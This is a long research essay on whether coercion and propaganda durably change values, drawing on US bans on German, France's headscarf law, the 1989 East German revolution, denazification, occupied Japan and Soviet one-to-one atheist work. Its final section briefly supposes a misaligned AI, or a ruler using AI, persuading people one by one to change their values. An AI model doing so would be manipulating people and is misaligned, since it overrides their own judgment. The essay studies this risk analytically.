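Bisin and Verdier report mixed evidence on whether parents try harder to pass on their values when they are in a minority. In the United States, small religious groups pass on their faith far more often than they would if children picked a religion at random from the people around them. But parents' estimated effort does not fall steadily as their group gets bigger, as it should if minority parents try harder. In Egypt, a study of 26 regions found that parents did more to pass on their preference for large or small families where fewer people shared it. In Britain, parents took more interest in their children's schooling in neighbourhoods with more educated people, which looks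 like the opposite pattern, unless the keenest parents had chosen to move there.

All of this evidence comes from comparing small groups with large ones. A small group isn't necessarily under threat, so testing whether parents respond to a threat requires studying a ban.

### Bans on German in American schools

Germans were the largest immigrant group in the United States before the First World War, and many of their children went to church schools that taught in German. Other Americans regarded them as patriotic and quick to fit in. After the United States entered the war in 1917, police arrested many German-Americans as spies, and a mob in Illinois lynched a man named Robert Prager. Between 1917 and 1923, 23 states restricted foreign languages in elementary schools. Ohio and Indiana went further than most in 1919 by banning German by name, even in private schools.

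Fouka (2016), in *Backlash*, compared these two states with their neighbours Michigan and Kentucky, which had no such laws. She started with 30,987 American-born sons of German parents who lived near the state borders in 1920, and found 14,593 of them in the 1930 or 1940 census. She used difference in differences to compare men young enough to have been at school under the ban with men who had already left school.

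The ban seems to have made the younger men more German. They gave their children more distinctively German names, with a typical change about as large as switching from Ted to Adelbert. They were also 7 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry another German-American. In a separate sample of men who joined the army between 1940 and 1942, those schooled under the ban were about 7 percentage points less likely to have volunteered instead of waiting for the draft. This is a large effect, because only 13 per cent of the younger men had volunteered.

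The marriage result is the least reliable. The estimate had the opposite sign before Fouka accounted for how many potential German spouses were available. She also reassigned the ban at random 10,000 times to see how often chance would produce results as large as hers. The findings on names and volunteering held up, but the one on marriage did not.

A more basic worry is that Ohio and Indiana may have passed their laws because people there disliked Germans more, and that this hostility could have caused the backlash. Fouka replies that the campaign against German was about as intense in Michigan, and that hostility peaked during the war and should have affected older men at least as much. She also found no effect on Italian-Americans, who had no comparable network of schools to lose. These are good answers, but a comparison of four states can't completely rule out some other local difference.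 The size of the volunteering effect is also a little suspicious, because the bans lasted only about four years before the Supreme Court ended them in private schools in 1923, and many of the boys had never had lessons in German.

Parents' extra effort explains some of the pattern. The effect on names was larger where Germans were a smaller share of the population and where more people were Lutherans, whose churches were especially attached to the language. In families with a German father and a non-German mother, the ban had no such effect and if anything made names less German, as the formula implies for lukewarm families. *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash* (Fouka 2023) also cites figures on Sunday schools and German-language church services as a sign that families and churches made up for what the schools had stopped teaching.

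But sons of mixed couples became just as reluctant to volunteer as sons of two German parents. If their parents weren't teaching them to be more German, they may have resented a country that had treated their father's language as a disgrace. Such resentment is easier to create than an ethnic identity, and parents don't have to pass it on.

The ban on German in schools also did much of what it was meant to do. Most church schools never went back to teaching in German after 1923, and the number of high-school students learning the language never recovered. The men affected by the ban felt more German, but their children had fewer places to learn the language.

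### The French headscarf law

In 2004 France banned conspicuous religious symbols from state schools, which mainly affected Muslim girls who wore headscarves. In *Political Secularism and Muslim Integration in the West*, Abdelgadir and Fouka (2020) used France's labour force survey to study how these girls fared as adults. They measured the gap between Muslim and non-Muslim women who were at school when the ban began, and compared it with the gap among women who had already finished. Among the older women, education had been changing at a similar rate for Muslims and non-Muslims.

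After the ban, more Muslim girls dropped out of secondary school or took longer to finish, and the gap in completion more than doubled. Abdelgadir and Fouka estimate that the law also widened the employment gap by more than a third and the gap in labour force participation by more than half. Muslim men of the same age had only a small and temporary dip in their schooling. If general hostility to Muslims had been responsible, the men should have suffered too, although women in headscarves are easier to identify as Muslim.

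The affected women had a stronger religious identity, but they were also more likely to call themselves French, so this was not simply a backlash. Abdelgadir and Fouka think that the law treated the two identities as incompatible, and that the women responded by insisting on both. Some of the women may have exaggerated how French they felt, because being told that they weren't properly French gave them a good reason to tell an interviewer that they were. They were also more likely to report racism at school, but not on public transport, in shops or from the police, which makes it more likely that the law caused the change.

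The law got scarves out of classrooms without making these women less religious, and it left many of them with less education and worse job prospects. Its supporters wanted Muslims to be better integrated, but by most of these measures they became less integrated.

### When suppression met no backlash

Suppression often provokes no such backlash. Other American language laws from the same years required schools to teach in English. According to research summarised by SIOE, a scholarly society for the study of institutions, these laws had no average effect on whether immigrant children spoke English, could read and write, stayed in school or served in the Second World War. They did improve English literacy among children in city centres and children whose parents couldn't read or didn't speak English well. Most immigrant children were already learning English quickly, so there was little for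 the laws to change, and they may have caused little resentment.

Fouka lists nineteenth-century France and Catalonia as successes. Catalonia's schools brought back Catalan after the dictator Francisco Franco died, and their pupils came to identify more strongly with the region. She also lists two policies that caused a backlash: Turkey's secularisation of its schools and Prussia's attempts to make its minorities German. She suggests that such policies work better when people can realistically meet the demand, when joining the majority benefits them, and when the state reliably punishes refusal.

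East Germany's campaign against the churches meets all three conditions. Any family could send its child to the party's coming-of-age ceremony, doing so improved the child's prospects, and officials kept up the pressure for years. The ban on German fits them poorly. German-Americans had already joined the majority in most ways, so they gained little by giving up their language. The law punished schools and left parents free to speak German at home and hear it in church. The Moriscos had much stronger reasons to obey, but obeying didn't make officials trust them.

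The French law fits less well. A girl could comply by taking off her scarf at the school gate, and the state enforced the rule, yet her religious identity grew stronger. Like the Ohio and Indiana bans, the French law singled out a particular group, whereas most of the American language laws covered every foreign language. People seem to react most strongly when a measure insults them and leaves their families and congregations free to respond. This is a reasonable reading of a handful of cases, but researchers chose it after seeing the results, and someone could probably find a counterexample.

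Violence makes people hate the government, but it can also destroy the organisations that would have taught their children different values. Neundorf and Pop-Eleches cite research in which killing, torture and imprisonment turned people against a regime's principles, while restrictions on worship, meetings and movement were better at keeping the regime stable. People from countries that had recently been under right-wing dictatorships tended to lean left, and more so where the dictatorship had been more repressive. But the Soviet state repressed the church with extreme violence, and by 1991 most Russians had no religion.

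The cases that researchers can study are also a biased sample. A group that resisted is still around to answer surveys and give its children traditional names. If a state wiped out a dialect or a sect completely, nobody is left to report whether there was a backlash. The published cases therefore probably make suppression look less effective than it was.

### Why nobody saw 1989 coming

Open resistance was rare under communism because it was dangerous. In June 1953 about half a million East Germans joined a revolt, which the authorities crushed. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997) reports that mass demonstrations were then unheard of until 1989. People resisted in smaller ways, and *Workers' resistance and the demise of East Germany* (Kopstein, 1996) argues that workers' everyday resistance wore the state down over four decades. The country still appeared quiet in 1988, less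 than two years before it ceased to exist.

Kuran explains how a government can look secure and then suddenly fall. In his model, each person deciding which side to support in public weighs the discomfort of pretending and the reward or punishment for being seen on that side, which depends on how many others are already there. Nobody expects to change the outcome alone, so people don't join a protest merely because they want it to succeed. They join when the crowd is large enough that they would rather protest than keep lying. The crowd size at which a person joins is their threshold, and it is lower for people who are braver or who hate the government more.

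Take ten people with these thresholds:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The person with threshold 0 will protest alone. Everyone else is waiting for at least two others, so the protest stops at one. If one of the people with threshold 2 has a bad week and drops to 1, that person joins. Two protesters are enough to bring in the other person with threshold 2, three are enough for the person with threshold 3, and so on until all ten are protesting. The average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5.

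Even if everyone had answered honestly, an opinion poll would have shown almost no difference between these two groups. A more discontented country can also protest less. If all ten people had a threshold of 1, each would join a protest that one other person had started, but nobody would start one.

Protest looked safer in East Germany in 1989 because the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, seemed unwilling to send in troops, Poland's communists had lost an election in June, and Hungary had opened its border with Austria. From 25 September, people in Leipzig demonstrated on thirteen Mondays in a row. On 9 October thousands gathered in the city centre. According to the publisher's description of *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, no group had organised them. Neither the government nor the army tried to stop them. People who had stayed at home for fear of being shot now knew the danger was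 smaller than it had seemed. By 6 November more than 300,000 people were marching, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later.

Rulers had trouble seeing this coming because the fear that kept people obedient also kept them from telling the truth. Dissidents knew their own thresholds and perhaps those of a few friends, but they had to guess everyone else's from the same portraits and parades that the rulers saw. Outsiders also had trouble predicting it. In a 1989 survey published in German History in Documents and Images' *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*, only 23 per cent of West Germans expected the country to reunite in the foreseeable future.

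Earlier revolutions surprised people in much the same way. Kuran recounts that early in 1917, Lenin predicted in Switzerland that his generation would die before the revolution came. Three days before the tsar fell, the British ambassador reported "some disorders" but "nothing serious". In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against the Shah, publicly predicted victory but told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Kuran says that we could easily tell when people were about to take to the streets if their preferences were written on their foreheads.

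The weakness of this theory is that nobody can measure thresholds in advance, so it can explain either calm or revolt afterward by inferring that the thresholds were high or low. The model does imply that revolutions will keep surprising people, but that prediction wouldn't help a government or a dissident decide what to do. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* describes a computer simulation that, after some refinements, produced rare but sweeping collapses like those in the historical record. This shows that the mechanism could produce such collapses, but doesn't establish that it caused the historical ones.

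The sociologists Karl-Dieter Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern offer a rival explanation for the Leipzig protests, arguing that East Germans went into the streets because they overestimated their chances of success. Lohmann objects that their survey data are inadequate and that they overlook better theories of collective action. Their explanation conflicts with Kuran's model less than it seems to, because in his model someone who overestimates the size of the crowd will also join too early, and joining may help make the estimate come true.

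Kuran's model also gives a reason to doubt that everyone in the crowds opposed the old government. The person with threshold 9 joined only when everyone else had. He may have liked the old government and decided that it was no longer safe to say so. A revolution brings hidden opponents into the open, but it also gives the old government's supporters a reason to hide their views.

East Germans rejected their government but not everything it had taught them. Protestant churches in Leipzig had sheltered the prayer meetings that grew into the Monday marches, yet few East Germans joined a church afterwards.

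## How long do instilled values last once the pressure ends, and what reverses them?

Seven years after reunification, even the East Germans who had joined the protests of 1989 and 1990 were still more likely than West Germans to say that the state should look after people who were unemployed, ill or old. This had been one of the East German government's central ideas. Researchers have followed the preference for decades using data from a large survey in which people in both halves of Germany answered the same questions.

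### What East Germans expect from the state

The German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same households every year, asked in 1997, 2002 and 2017 who should be responsible for the financial security of families and of people who are unemployed, ill, old or in need of care. Answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces". Using the first two rounds, the economists Alesina and Fuchs-Schuendeln (2005) found in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* that East Germans wanted the state to do more than West Germans did. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived longest under communism. It was also shrinking, and the economists calculated that it would disappear in one to two generations, or about 20 to 40 years.

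The third round made that forecast look optimistic. In 1997, East Germans were more likely than otherwise similar West Germans to give the task wholly or mainly to the state, by 14.8 to 17.8 percentage points depending on who needed the help. By 2002 the gaps had shrunk by 3.6 to 6.5 points. Over the next fifteen years, only the gap on unemployment shrank by a statistically significant amount. The gap on illness fell by 1.5 points, to 9.8, and at that rate would take another 98 years to close. Chance could easily produce such a small change, so the 98-year figure isn't a serious prediction, but the earlier forecast also assumed a constant rate of change.

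Some of the convergence came from the West, where support for state provision rose on all five questions between 1997 and 2017. After 2002, hardly any of the convergence came from individuals changing their minds. The gap on the unemployment question narrowed by 6.8 points between 2002 and 2017 in the whole survey, but by only 0.5 among the 2,327 people who answered in all three rounds. Most of the narrowing happened because older people died and younger people, whose views differed less, took their place.

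However, East Germans' preference for the state may outlast the generations who lived under communism. In 2017 the survey included 867 people born between 1990 and 1999, who had never lived under it. Those with at least one East German parent leaned more towards the state on all five questions, although the difference was statistically significant only for families and old age. Once the analysis allowed for their parents' origins, being born in an eastern state made no detectable difference. This suggests that they learned the preference at home rather than from schoolmates or neighbours. But most people born in the East had eastern parents, so a sample this small can only roughly separate the two influences.

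### Was communism the cause?

Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, object that East and West Germans already differed before communism. The Allies drew the border along old state and provincial boundaries, so it separated regions with distinct histories. In 1925, blue-collar workers made up 35.6 per cent of the workforce in the counties that later became West Germany and 47.4 per cent in those that became East Germany. In December 1924, left-wing parties won 25.4 per cent of the vote in the future West and 40.6 per cent in the future East. Protestants in the East also took communion less often before the First World War, so their churches were already weaker before the East German government emptied them.

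Migration probably widened these differences. About a fifth of the East's population left for the West between 1945 and 1961, when the Berlin Wall closed the last easy route. They were better educated than West Germans and more likely to be self-employed, and in later surveys they wanted a smaller role for the state. Their departure would have made the East more favourable to state provision and the West less so, even if East German schools and newspapers had changed nobody's views.

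Defenders of the original finding reply that the gap is larger among people who spent longer under communism, and that individual East Germans moved towards western views after reunification. Selective migration would also produce the first pattern, because everyone who chose to leave before 1961 belonged to the older generations, and their departure would make the older East Germans who stayed the most distinctive. The second reply is more convincing, because a difference that had survived since the 1920s would be unlikely to start fading within a few years of reunification.

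Becker and colleagues accept that communism had some lasting effect on political preferences, but think many studies exaggerate it. They also cite evidence from within East Germany that doesn't depend on a comparison with the West. Near the western border, the government moved whole villages and subjected people to frequent checks, which evidently turned people there against the regime. After reunification, the successor to the ruling communist party won fewer votes in this area than in the rest of the East, although the area had if anything voted more communist before 1933.

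Even if communism caused the preference for state provision, East Germans may have acquired it because they liked living with guaranteed jobs and state care, rather than through propaganda. Or they may have come to want protection after 1990, when many eastern firms closed and unemployment rose sharply. The survey first included the question in 1997, too late to show what people thought before the closures.

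Unemployment explains part of the gap between East and West. Controlling for the unemployment rate in each person's state reduces the estimated 1997 difference by about a quarter to a third. The true share could be larger, because a state's rate is a crude measure of how insecure people felt. But most of the difference remains, and people in East and West with similar incomes and jobs still gave different answers.

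Separating indoctrination from experience is harder. In 2018 the survey asked East Germans about their lives before 1990, which lets researchers compare supporters of the old regime (party members and people in sensitive public jobs) with people who had joined the protests. The supporters had been keener than the protesters on state help for families and for people needing care. Perhaps they had believed more of the doctrine, but they may also have gained more from the system. The protesters are very unlikely to have been firm believers in the doctrine, yet in 1997 they too wanted more from the state than West Germans did on four of the five questions.

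East Germans' attitudes to shares also depend on how the old system treated them. They still invest less in the stock market than West Germans, and Becker and colleagues report that the gap seems wider for people from cities that the regime used as showcases. Those who had suffered heavy pollution or restrictions on their religion invest more. All of them had heard that capitalism was exploitation, but people seem to have kept believing it more often when the system had treated them well. Soviet emigrants were selective in much the same way. Experience of a welfare state therefore seems to explain most of what East Germans still expect from the government better than indoctrination does.

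### Years under communism across eastern Europe

If living under communism changes people, more years of it should change them more. Pop-Eleches and Tucker tested this in *Communist socialization and post-communist economic and political attitudes* (2014), using surveys conducted in 14 formerly communist countries between 1990 and 2001. They counted the years each person had lived under communism after age six.

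The researchers had to separate the effect of years spent under communism from the effect of age. Where communism had lasted 45 years, a 55-year-old and a 75-year-old in 1990 had both lived through all of it, so a difference between them can't come from the length of their exposure. Communism also began much earlier in Russia than in Poland, so people of the same age in the two countries had lived under it for different lengths of time.

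People who had lived under communism for thirty more years supported democracy less by half a standard deviation, equivalent to moving from the middle of the population to about the 31st percentile. The difference was about 60 per cent smaller when the comparison was limited to people in the same country and year, which suggests that much of it reflected differences between countries. The corresponding difference in support for capitalism was a quarter of a standard deviation, and most of it remained under the stricter comparison.

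Years under Stalinist rule had weaker effects on support for democracy than years under the less violent but still repressive governments that followed, and years under reforming governments had almost none. Pop-Eleches and Tucker suggest that Stalinism may have created both firm believers and firm opponents, whose views cancel out in the average. East Germany was the only one of the 14 countries where longer exposure to communist rule did not reduce support for democracy. The researchers suggest that possible reasons include West German television and East Germany's unusual transition, in which it joined an existing democracy instead of building its own.

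*Communism's Shadow* (2017) found that citizens of post-communist countries were less supportive of democracy and markets, and more supportive of state welfare, than people in the rest of the world. In the interview *The effects of living through communism* (ZOiS, 2018), Pop-Eleches, who co-wrote the book, says that attitudes were surprisingly uniform across post-communist countries, although some economies had collapsed and others had done fairly well. This counts against explaining the attitudes as a reaction to the economic collapse of the 1990s, which should have faded as conditions improved. A 2019 Good Authority article by the same researchers adds that each extra year under communism went with more support for welfare and less for democracy, and that current conditions explained much less.

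They found no such legacy for gender equality, which communist governments praised but practised only in part. People who had lived under communism as adolescents were more supportive of gender equality, but those who had done so as adults were less supportive. Tucker suggests that schools were one place where the regimes treated girls as equals, whereas women who had jobs still did most of the housework.

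Findings conflict on when people are most easily influenced. In the 2014 article, childhood exposure to communism reduced support for democracy, while adult exposure had no detectable effect in comparisons within countries. Pop-Eleches, describing the book, says that living under communism as an adult did much to shape attitudes to democracy, markets and welfare. The book used more surveys and a wider comparison, but the conflict is still a reason not to assume that only children can absorb a regime's values.

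Among younger voters, left-wing views have faded faster than doubts about democracy, according to Good Authority. The researchers think this may help explain the success of right-wing populists in Poland and Hungary, who attacked communism but also promised generous welfare. But the youngest of these voters barely lived under communism, so if its legacy explains their doubts, they must have learned them from someone else. They may instead dislike how their own democracies have worked.

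### East German schooling in men and women

The fall of the Berlin Wall cut short the communist education of East Germans who were still in school. Those born between 1945 and 1971 had generally spent about twelve years in the country's schools, and each birth year after 1971 meant one year less. If this schooling shaped attitudes, attitudes should change more steeply with birth year from 1971 on. Testing for that change separates the effect of schooling from any gradual difference between older and younger people.

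A youth research institute surveyed about 5,000 East Germans in late 1989 and 1990, before reunification. Among people born around 1971, each extra year of school lowered support for capitalism or reunification, or raised support for a reformed socialism, by roughly 4 to 7 percentage points. Nobody in the comparison had yet studied under a western curriculum, so western lessons can't explain the difference. The effect was about the same for boys and girls.

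More than 25 years later, the pattern remained only among men. Those with more East German schooling were less satisfied with the market economy, less willing to call East Germany a dictatorship and more likely to vote for the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a radical-right party. The estimates for women were five to ten times smaller and not distinguishable from zero. West Germans born in the same years did not show the pattern, so it is less likely that an event affecting all Germans caused it.

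This differs from earlier findings that communist teaching had influenced women less to begin with. In East Germany it seems to have influenced both sexes, but its influence on women later faded. Differences in income or employment don't seem to explain why the sexes diverged, since extra East German schooling had no detectable effect on either, for men or women. Military service can't easily explain it either, because men's and women's attitudes were still similar in 1990. Women may have adapted more readily to the new society. East German women who finished their education after reunification increasingly did better than the men. But those women were younger than the ones who had completed their schooling under communism, so their success is only indirect evidence of how the older women adapted.

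The AfD result is also an odd kind of persistence, because East German schools taught socialism and friendship between peoples, not hostility to immigrants. People may vote for the party because they distrust the political system that replaced East Germany, in which case the schools instilled a loyalty or a resentment more than a doctrine. The later surveys also used different questions and different respondents, so they can't show that individual women dropped the views they held in 1990. The findings apply to people born close to 1971, who were just becoming adults when the change came.

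### Denazification in West Germany

East Germans' views changed after 1990 mainly because they were living in a new country. After 1945, by contrast, the Western Allies deliberately tried to change what Germans believed. They took control of the media, replaced schoolbooks and made some people visit concentration camps. Denazification, their programme for removing Nazis from positions of influence, required millions of people to fill in questionnaires about their past. Tribunals then sorted suspects into five categories of responsibility.

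Early results of denazification were poor. German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in Attitudes toward National Socialism (1945–47)* records that 53 per cent of adults in the American occupation area called National Socialism "a good idea badly carried out" in November 1945. The figure fell to 42 per cent in July 1946, then rose to 55 per cent in August 1947. Among people under 30, who had grown up with Nazi schools and youth groups, the figure was 68 per cent.

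"A good idea" is vague, and some respondents may have meant full employment rather than racial war. But in another occupation survey, a third agreed that Jews should not have the same rights as "Aryans". Respondents in these surveys were talking to interviewers who worked for the occupying army, so if they hid anything, it was more likely sympathy for the Nazis than opposition.

The programme also lost public support. Kater, in *Problems of Political Reeducation in West Germany, 1945-1960*, reports that satisfaction with denazification in the American zone fell from 57 per cent in 1946 to 17 per cent in 1949. The rules for denazification kept changing, and the Allies disagreed about how to apply them. The schools had too few acceptable teachers and very few new textbooks. In the summer of 1945 the military government dismissed as many as 65 per cent of Bavaria's primary teachers, but at least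 85 per cent of them had returned by about 1947. For the first few years, many West German children therefore learned democracy from people who had recently taught Nazism.

West Germans did not quickly become more critical of the Nazi years after their state was founded in 1949. Between May 1951 and December 1952, the share who saw more good than bad in Nazism rose from 34 to 44 per cent. In May 1951 the Socialist Reich Party, a direct successor to the Nazi party, won 11 per cent of the vote in Lower Saxony. The authorities banned it in October 1952, and its rivals on the far right did badly in the 1953 national election.

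Opinion changed greatly over the next two decades. In 1951 the Allensbach Institute asked West Germans when in the twentieth century Germany had been best off. About four in ten chose the years of Nazi rule before the war, and only 2 per cent chose the present. By 1970 about 80 per cent chose the present. The answers could reflect wages more than values, but support for democracy rose too. The share of West Germans who thought it better for a country to have several parties rose from about half in 1950 to about nine in ten by the late 1970s.

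Generational replacement can't explain the early part of this change. Younger people were the most favourable to Nazism in 1947, so as older people died, support for it among adults should have grown until a post-war generation came of age. Many people who grew up under Hitler must have changed their minds as adults, or at least their survey answers.

Defeat alone can't explain it either, because half the population still liked the idea of National Socialism two years after losing the war. Germany had also lost a war in 1918 and acquired a democracy, which collapsed within fifteen years. Prosperity was one big difference the second time. Kater notes that the far right declined faster once the "economic miracle", West Germany's long boom, got under way in late 1952. The new institutions probably mattered as well, since the courts could ban extremist parties and Allied troops made another dictatorship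 very unlikely. These all happened together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But re-education was most intense in the years when attitudes improved least.

### Did fairer denazification work better?

The Allies ran denazification differently in each occupation zone, so comparing the zones gives a rough test of the policy. The Americans investigated a large part of the population and often punished minor Nazis before dealing with the important ones, many of whom escaped. The British concentrated on powerful party members. The Soviets removed senior officials, especially judges, but encouraged ordinary Nazis who hadn't committed major crimes to join the Communists.

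Voigtländer and Voth (2012), in *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, compared the occupation zones using the same 1996 and 2006 surveys that had shown them the lasting effect of Nazi schooling. Committed anti-Semites made up 6.7 per cent of people in the former American zone and 7.6 per cent in the French, but only 3.9 per cent in the British and 3.0 per cent in the Soviet. The order stayed the same after they adjusted for local pre-war votes for anti-Semitic parties and the Nazis. They conclude that Germans accepted a process that punished the leaders and resented one that punished everybody.

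This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. With only four zones, any other lasting difference between them could produce the same pattern. The former Soviet zone then spent forty years under communism, and the sample included few towns from the French zone, so the evidence comes mainly from comparing the British and American zones, which also differed in religion and local politics. Voigtländer and Voth found a similar contrast among towns within 100 kilometres of the border between those two zones, so these differences are less likely to explain it, though they still could. The surveys also took place half a century after the tribunals closed.

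Reinstatements could also have undermined the American programme, even if Germans had thought it fair. By 1948 more than 80 per cent of the civil servants it had dismissed were back in their jobs. People saw former Nazis return to office, so they had little reason to think they would suffer for their own views.

### The occupation of Japan

The United States also occupied Japan, from 1945 to 1952, but governed through the existing Japanese authorities and kept Emperor Hirohito on the throne. In December 1945 the occupiers ended state support for Shinto, the religion that had taught reverence for the emperor, and suspended school courses in morals, history and geography. Teachers had pupils black out militarist passages in their old textbooks. On 1 January 1946 the emperor publicly denied that he was divine. A new constitution, which took effect in 1947, made him a symbol of the state, gave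 women equal rights and renounced war.

The occupiers also barred about 200,000 people from public life, most of them military officers. As in Germany, many later returned. Nobusuke Kishi, a wartime cabinet minister whom the Americans had imprisoned as a suspected war criminal, became prime minister in 1957.

Japan's renunciation of war found support almost immediately. In a poll of some 2,000 people reported by the newspaper *Mainichi* in May 1946, 70 per cent thought the clause was necessary. The respondents were mostly well educated, and the occupiers censored the press, so the figure may exaggerate the support. But the occupation ended in 1952, and by the constitution's seventieth anniversary in 2017 Japan had not changed a word of it, even though conservative governments had long wanted to.

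Re-education had barely begun by May 1946 and Japan's economic boom was years away, so neither can be the main reason for this early support. War had just brought the Japanese hunger, defeat and the bombing of nearly all their big cities. The old value had visibly ruined them, and the occupiers gave them an alternative they could adopt without rejecting their emperor.

Attitudes to authority changed more slowly. Japan's Institute of Statistical Mathematics has regularly asked whether it is better to leave things to good political leaders than to have the people debate them. The share saying yes fell from 43 per cent in 1953 to about 30 per cent by the 1960s. By then many voters had gone through the new schools, but they had also become richer and had lived under elected governments for years. Japan had held competitive elections in the 1920s, so the occupation was partly reviving something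 older people remembered.

### Which values fade, and how

People seem to change their minds fastest about governments and institutions they can see for themselves. Becker and colleagues report that East Germans' trust in institutions moved towards western levels after reunification, but their lower trust in other people did not. West Germans came to prefer the postwar republic once it had made them better off. Views that depend on how well a government performs can change within ten or twenty years, in adults as well as children.

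Expectations about what the state owes its citizens fade more slowly. Reunified Germany had a large welfare state, so East Germans who wanted more public support met little hostility, had little reason to reconsider, and could safely pass the preference on to their children. East Germans also still hold more equal views of men's and women's roles than West Germans do, and the gap shows no sign of closing. However, women in the east were already more likely than women in the west to have jobs in 1925, before communist rule.

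The loss of religion in East Germany has proved even harder to reverse, partly because families had stopped passing their faith on. Once a regime has removed a value from families, that value may not return unless someone teaches it again, whereas the values the regime added have to survive competition from other views.

Prejudice against a minority can outlast the government that promoted it by generations, partly because people can keep it without ever meeting a member of the group. Voigtländer and Voth cite an American estimate that almost 40 per cent of Germans were anti-Semites in 1946. They also cite West German surveys that put the share at about a third in the early 1950s and found similar shares into the 1970s. In a 1989 survey, 14 per cent of West Germans had strongly negative views of Jews. These studies used different definitions, so we can judge the decline only roughly, but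 it was clearly much slower than the collapse of support for Nazi rule.

Local anti-Semitism persisted less where the population had changed. More than 10 million Germans fled or were driven west at the end of the Second World War, and the authorities sent them wherever there was housing. In towns that took in many of these refugees, a strong vote for anti-Semitic parties before 1914 predicts attitudes toward Jews today less well. The newcomers hadn't grown up with the town's old opinions, though they weren't necessarily more tolerant, and local children now had neighbours who might not repeat those opinions.

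## Would fitting the message to each person have made the difference?

Everyone who read a Nazi schoolbook or a Soviet newspaper got the same words. Some people think this is why so many attempts to remake values disappointed their organisers, since a devout grandmother and a bored apprentice need different arguments. An AI could talk to each of them separately and adapt its arguments. If that would make a big difference, past failures are weak evidence of what a ruler with AI, or a misaligned AI, could achieve.

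This argument assumes that earlier projects didn't fit their message to individuals and that doing so would have helped a lot. Historical evidence can test the first assumption, and recent experiments with chatbots can partly test the second.

### What "targeting" can mean

People use the word "targeting" for three activities that can succeed or fail separately. Selection means choosing whom to address. Tailoring means changing the content to suit the person. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) quotes a broad definition of tailoring as any method of "creating communications individualized for their receivers". Adjustment means learning from a person's replies over a long conversation and changing the approach to suit them.

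Suppose a government wants farmers to stop believing that land should stay in the family. It could target only farmers who have quarrelled with their children. It could tailor its message by telling a sick farmer about pensions and an indebted one about loans. Or it could send someone to drink tea with the same farmer every week for a year. The visitor might learn that the farmer doesn't care about pensions or loans but once made a promise to his dying father, and then focus on that promise when trying to persuade him.

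Selecting whom to target saves effort, but it doesn't make anyone easier to persuade. An election campaign can win by moving a few waverers, but a government that wants to change a whole population also has to change the people whose minds are made up, whom a selective campaign would skip.

Tailoring helps only if people respond differently to the same argument. Suppose half the population moves 8 points towards a policy on hearing that it saves money and 4 points on hearing that it is fair, while the other half does the reverse. Giving everyone the same argument moves opinion by 6 points on average, while giving each person the argument that moves them more shifts it by 8. If the money argument works better on everyone, tailoring gains nothing. It may also gain little when the persuader has time to make both arguments.

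Adjusting the message to each person was the hardest part before AI, because it took so much of a persuader's time. Some projects did it anyway. In the Chinese prisons that Lifton studied, cellmates argued with one foreign prisoner for months and responded to every confession he wrote, yet hardly any such prisoners stayed converted after their release.

### One atheist for one believer

The Soviet Union tried a gentler version on people living at home. Convinced believers rarely went to atheist lectures, so the party promoted "individual work", in which an atheist took responsibility for a particular believer, befriended them and tried to argue them out of their faith. Officials tended to picture believers as lonely people eager to confide in a sympathetic comrade, but the atheists they sent often found otherwise.

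*Atheistic propaganda in the Udmurt ASSR during the period of Khrushchev's persecutions* (Sekretarev, 2023) uses party archives from a region west of the Urals. In December 1963, a district party secretary there complained that local atheists couldn't name a single believing family that had taken down its icons and broken with the church. He thought only such cases should count as success. Many communists and teachers had icons at home too, and said their grandmothers wouldn't let them take the icons down. At one state farm in 1962, the priest was the only individual subscriber to the atheist magazine *Science and Religion*.

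Sekretarev was a student at a Russian Orthodox academy and has no sympathy for the campaign, but these complaints come from the party's own files. They may still be exaggerated, since an official who wants his subordinates to work harder has a reason to describe their results as terrible.

Like the atheist lecturers, the visitors often knew little about religion. A 1964 brochure on individual work acknowledged that some propagandists thought they needed to know the Bible well, but said that firm communist conviction and a knowledge of Marxism-Leninism brought at least as much success. A propagandist who followed this advice would have visited believers one at a time but told them all much the same thing.

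*"Scientific Atheism" in Action* (Klimova and Molostova, 2013) reproduces a conversation in which researchers both questioned and argued with Zaitseva, a villager with one year of schooling. They asked her whether, according to the Bible, God had created woman without a soul, and she answered that God could not have done that. They explained the scientific account of human origins, and she said it was easier to understand that God had made people. When they asked why an almighty God let men fly into the heavens, she said perhaps he couldn't deal with machines, and admitted that this gave her doubts. She also said she prayed every day, went to hospital when she was ill, and expected to find out in the next world who was right.

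Klimova and Molostova think Zaitseva was afraid of her visitors and partly told them what they wanted to hear, so even her doubts may not have been real. The visitors did adjust to her replies, but by looking for the next contradiction, and they got the Bible wrong.

In three villages in the Voronezh region, researchers also sorted 334 convinced believers into four groups by how they imagined God. Only 64 held to the church's doctrine of the Trinity. Another 118 pictured God in human form, for example as an old man. This classification could have been useful for tailoring arguments, but the researchers mostly used the answers to show that believers were ignorant.

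Dobson (2015), in *The Social Scientist Meets the "Believer"*, closely read fourteen transcripts of interviews with believers in the Ivanovo region from 1964 and 1965. Many of the people interviewed in such research were elderly women from peasant or working-class families. Some were cagey, but others apparently welcomed the chance to talk about their hard and lonely lives with someone who wanted to know what they thought about God. A sympathetic listener may get further than a lecturer, but their willingness to talk doesn't show that they were giving up their faith.

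It is unclear how many believers had an atheist assigned to them, but individual work didn't replace lectures everywhere. In *Atheist Propaganda in the Buryat ASSR*, Dashkovskiy and Traudt (2025) found that in Buryatia, a partly Buddhist region of Siberia, lectures remained the main method from the late 1960s until the end of Soviet rule.

These cases show that individual persuasion has been tried, but they are weak evidence that it can't work. The visitors were poorly prepared, and people had good reason not to be frank with them. Anyone who still openly believed in 1964 had kept their faith through more than forty years of Soviet rule, so the atheists were trying to persuade the people least likely to change their minds. A modern chatbot can discuss the Bible far more knowledgeably than those visitors could, and with millions of people at once.

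### What personal data adds to a chatbot's arguments

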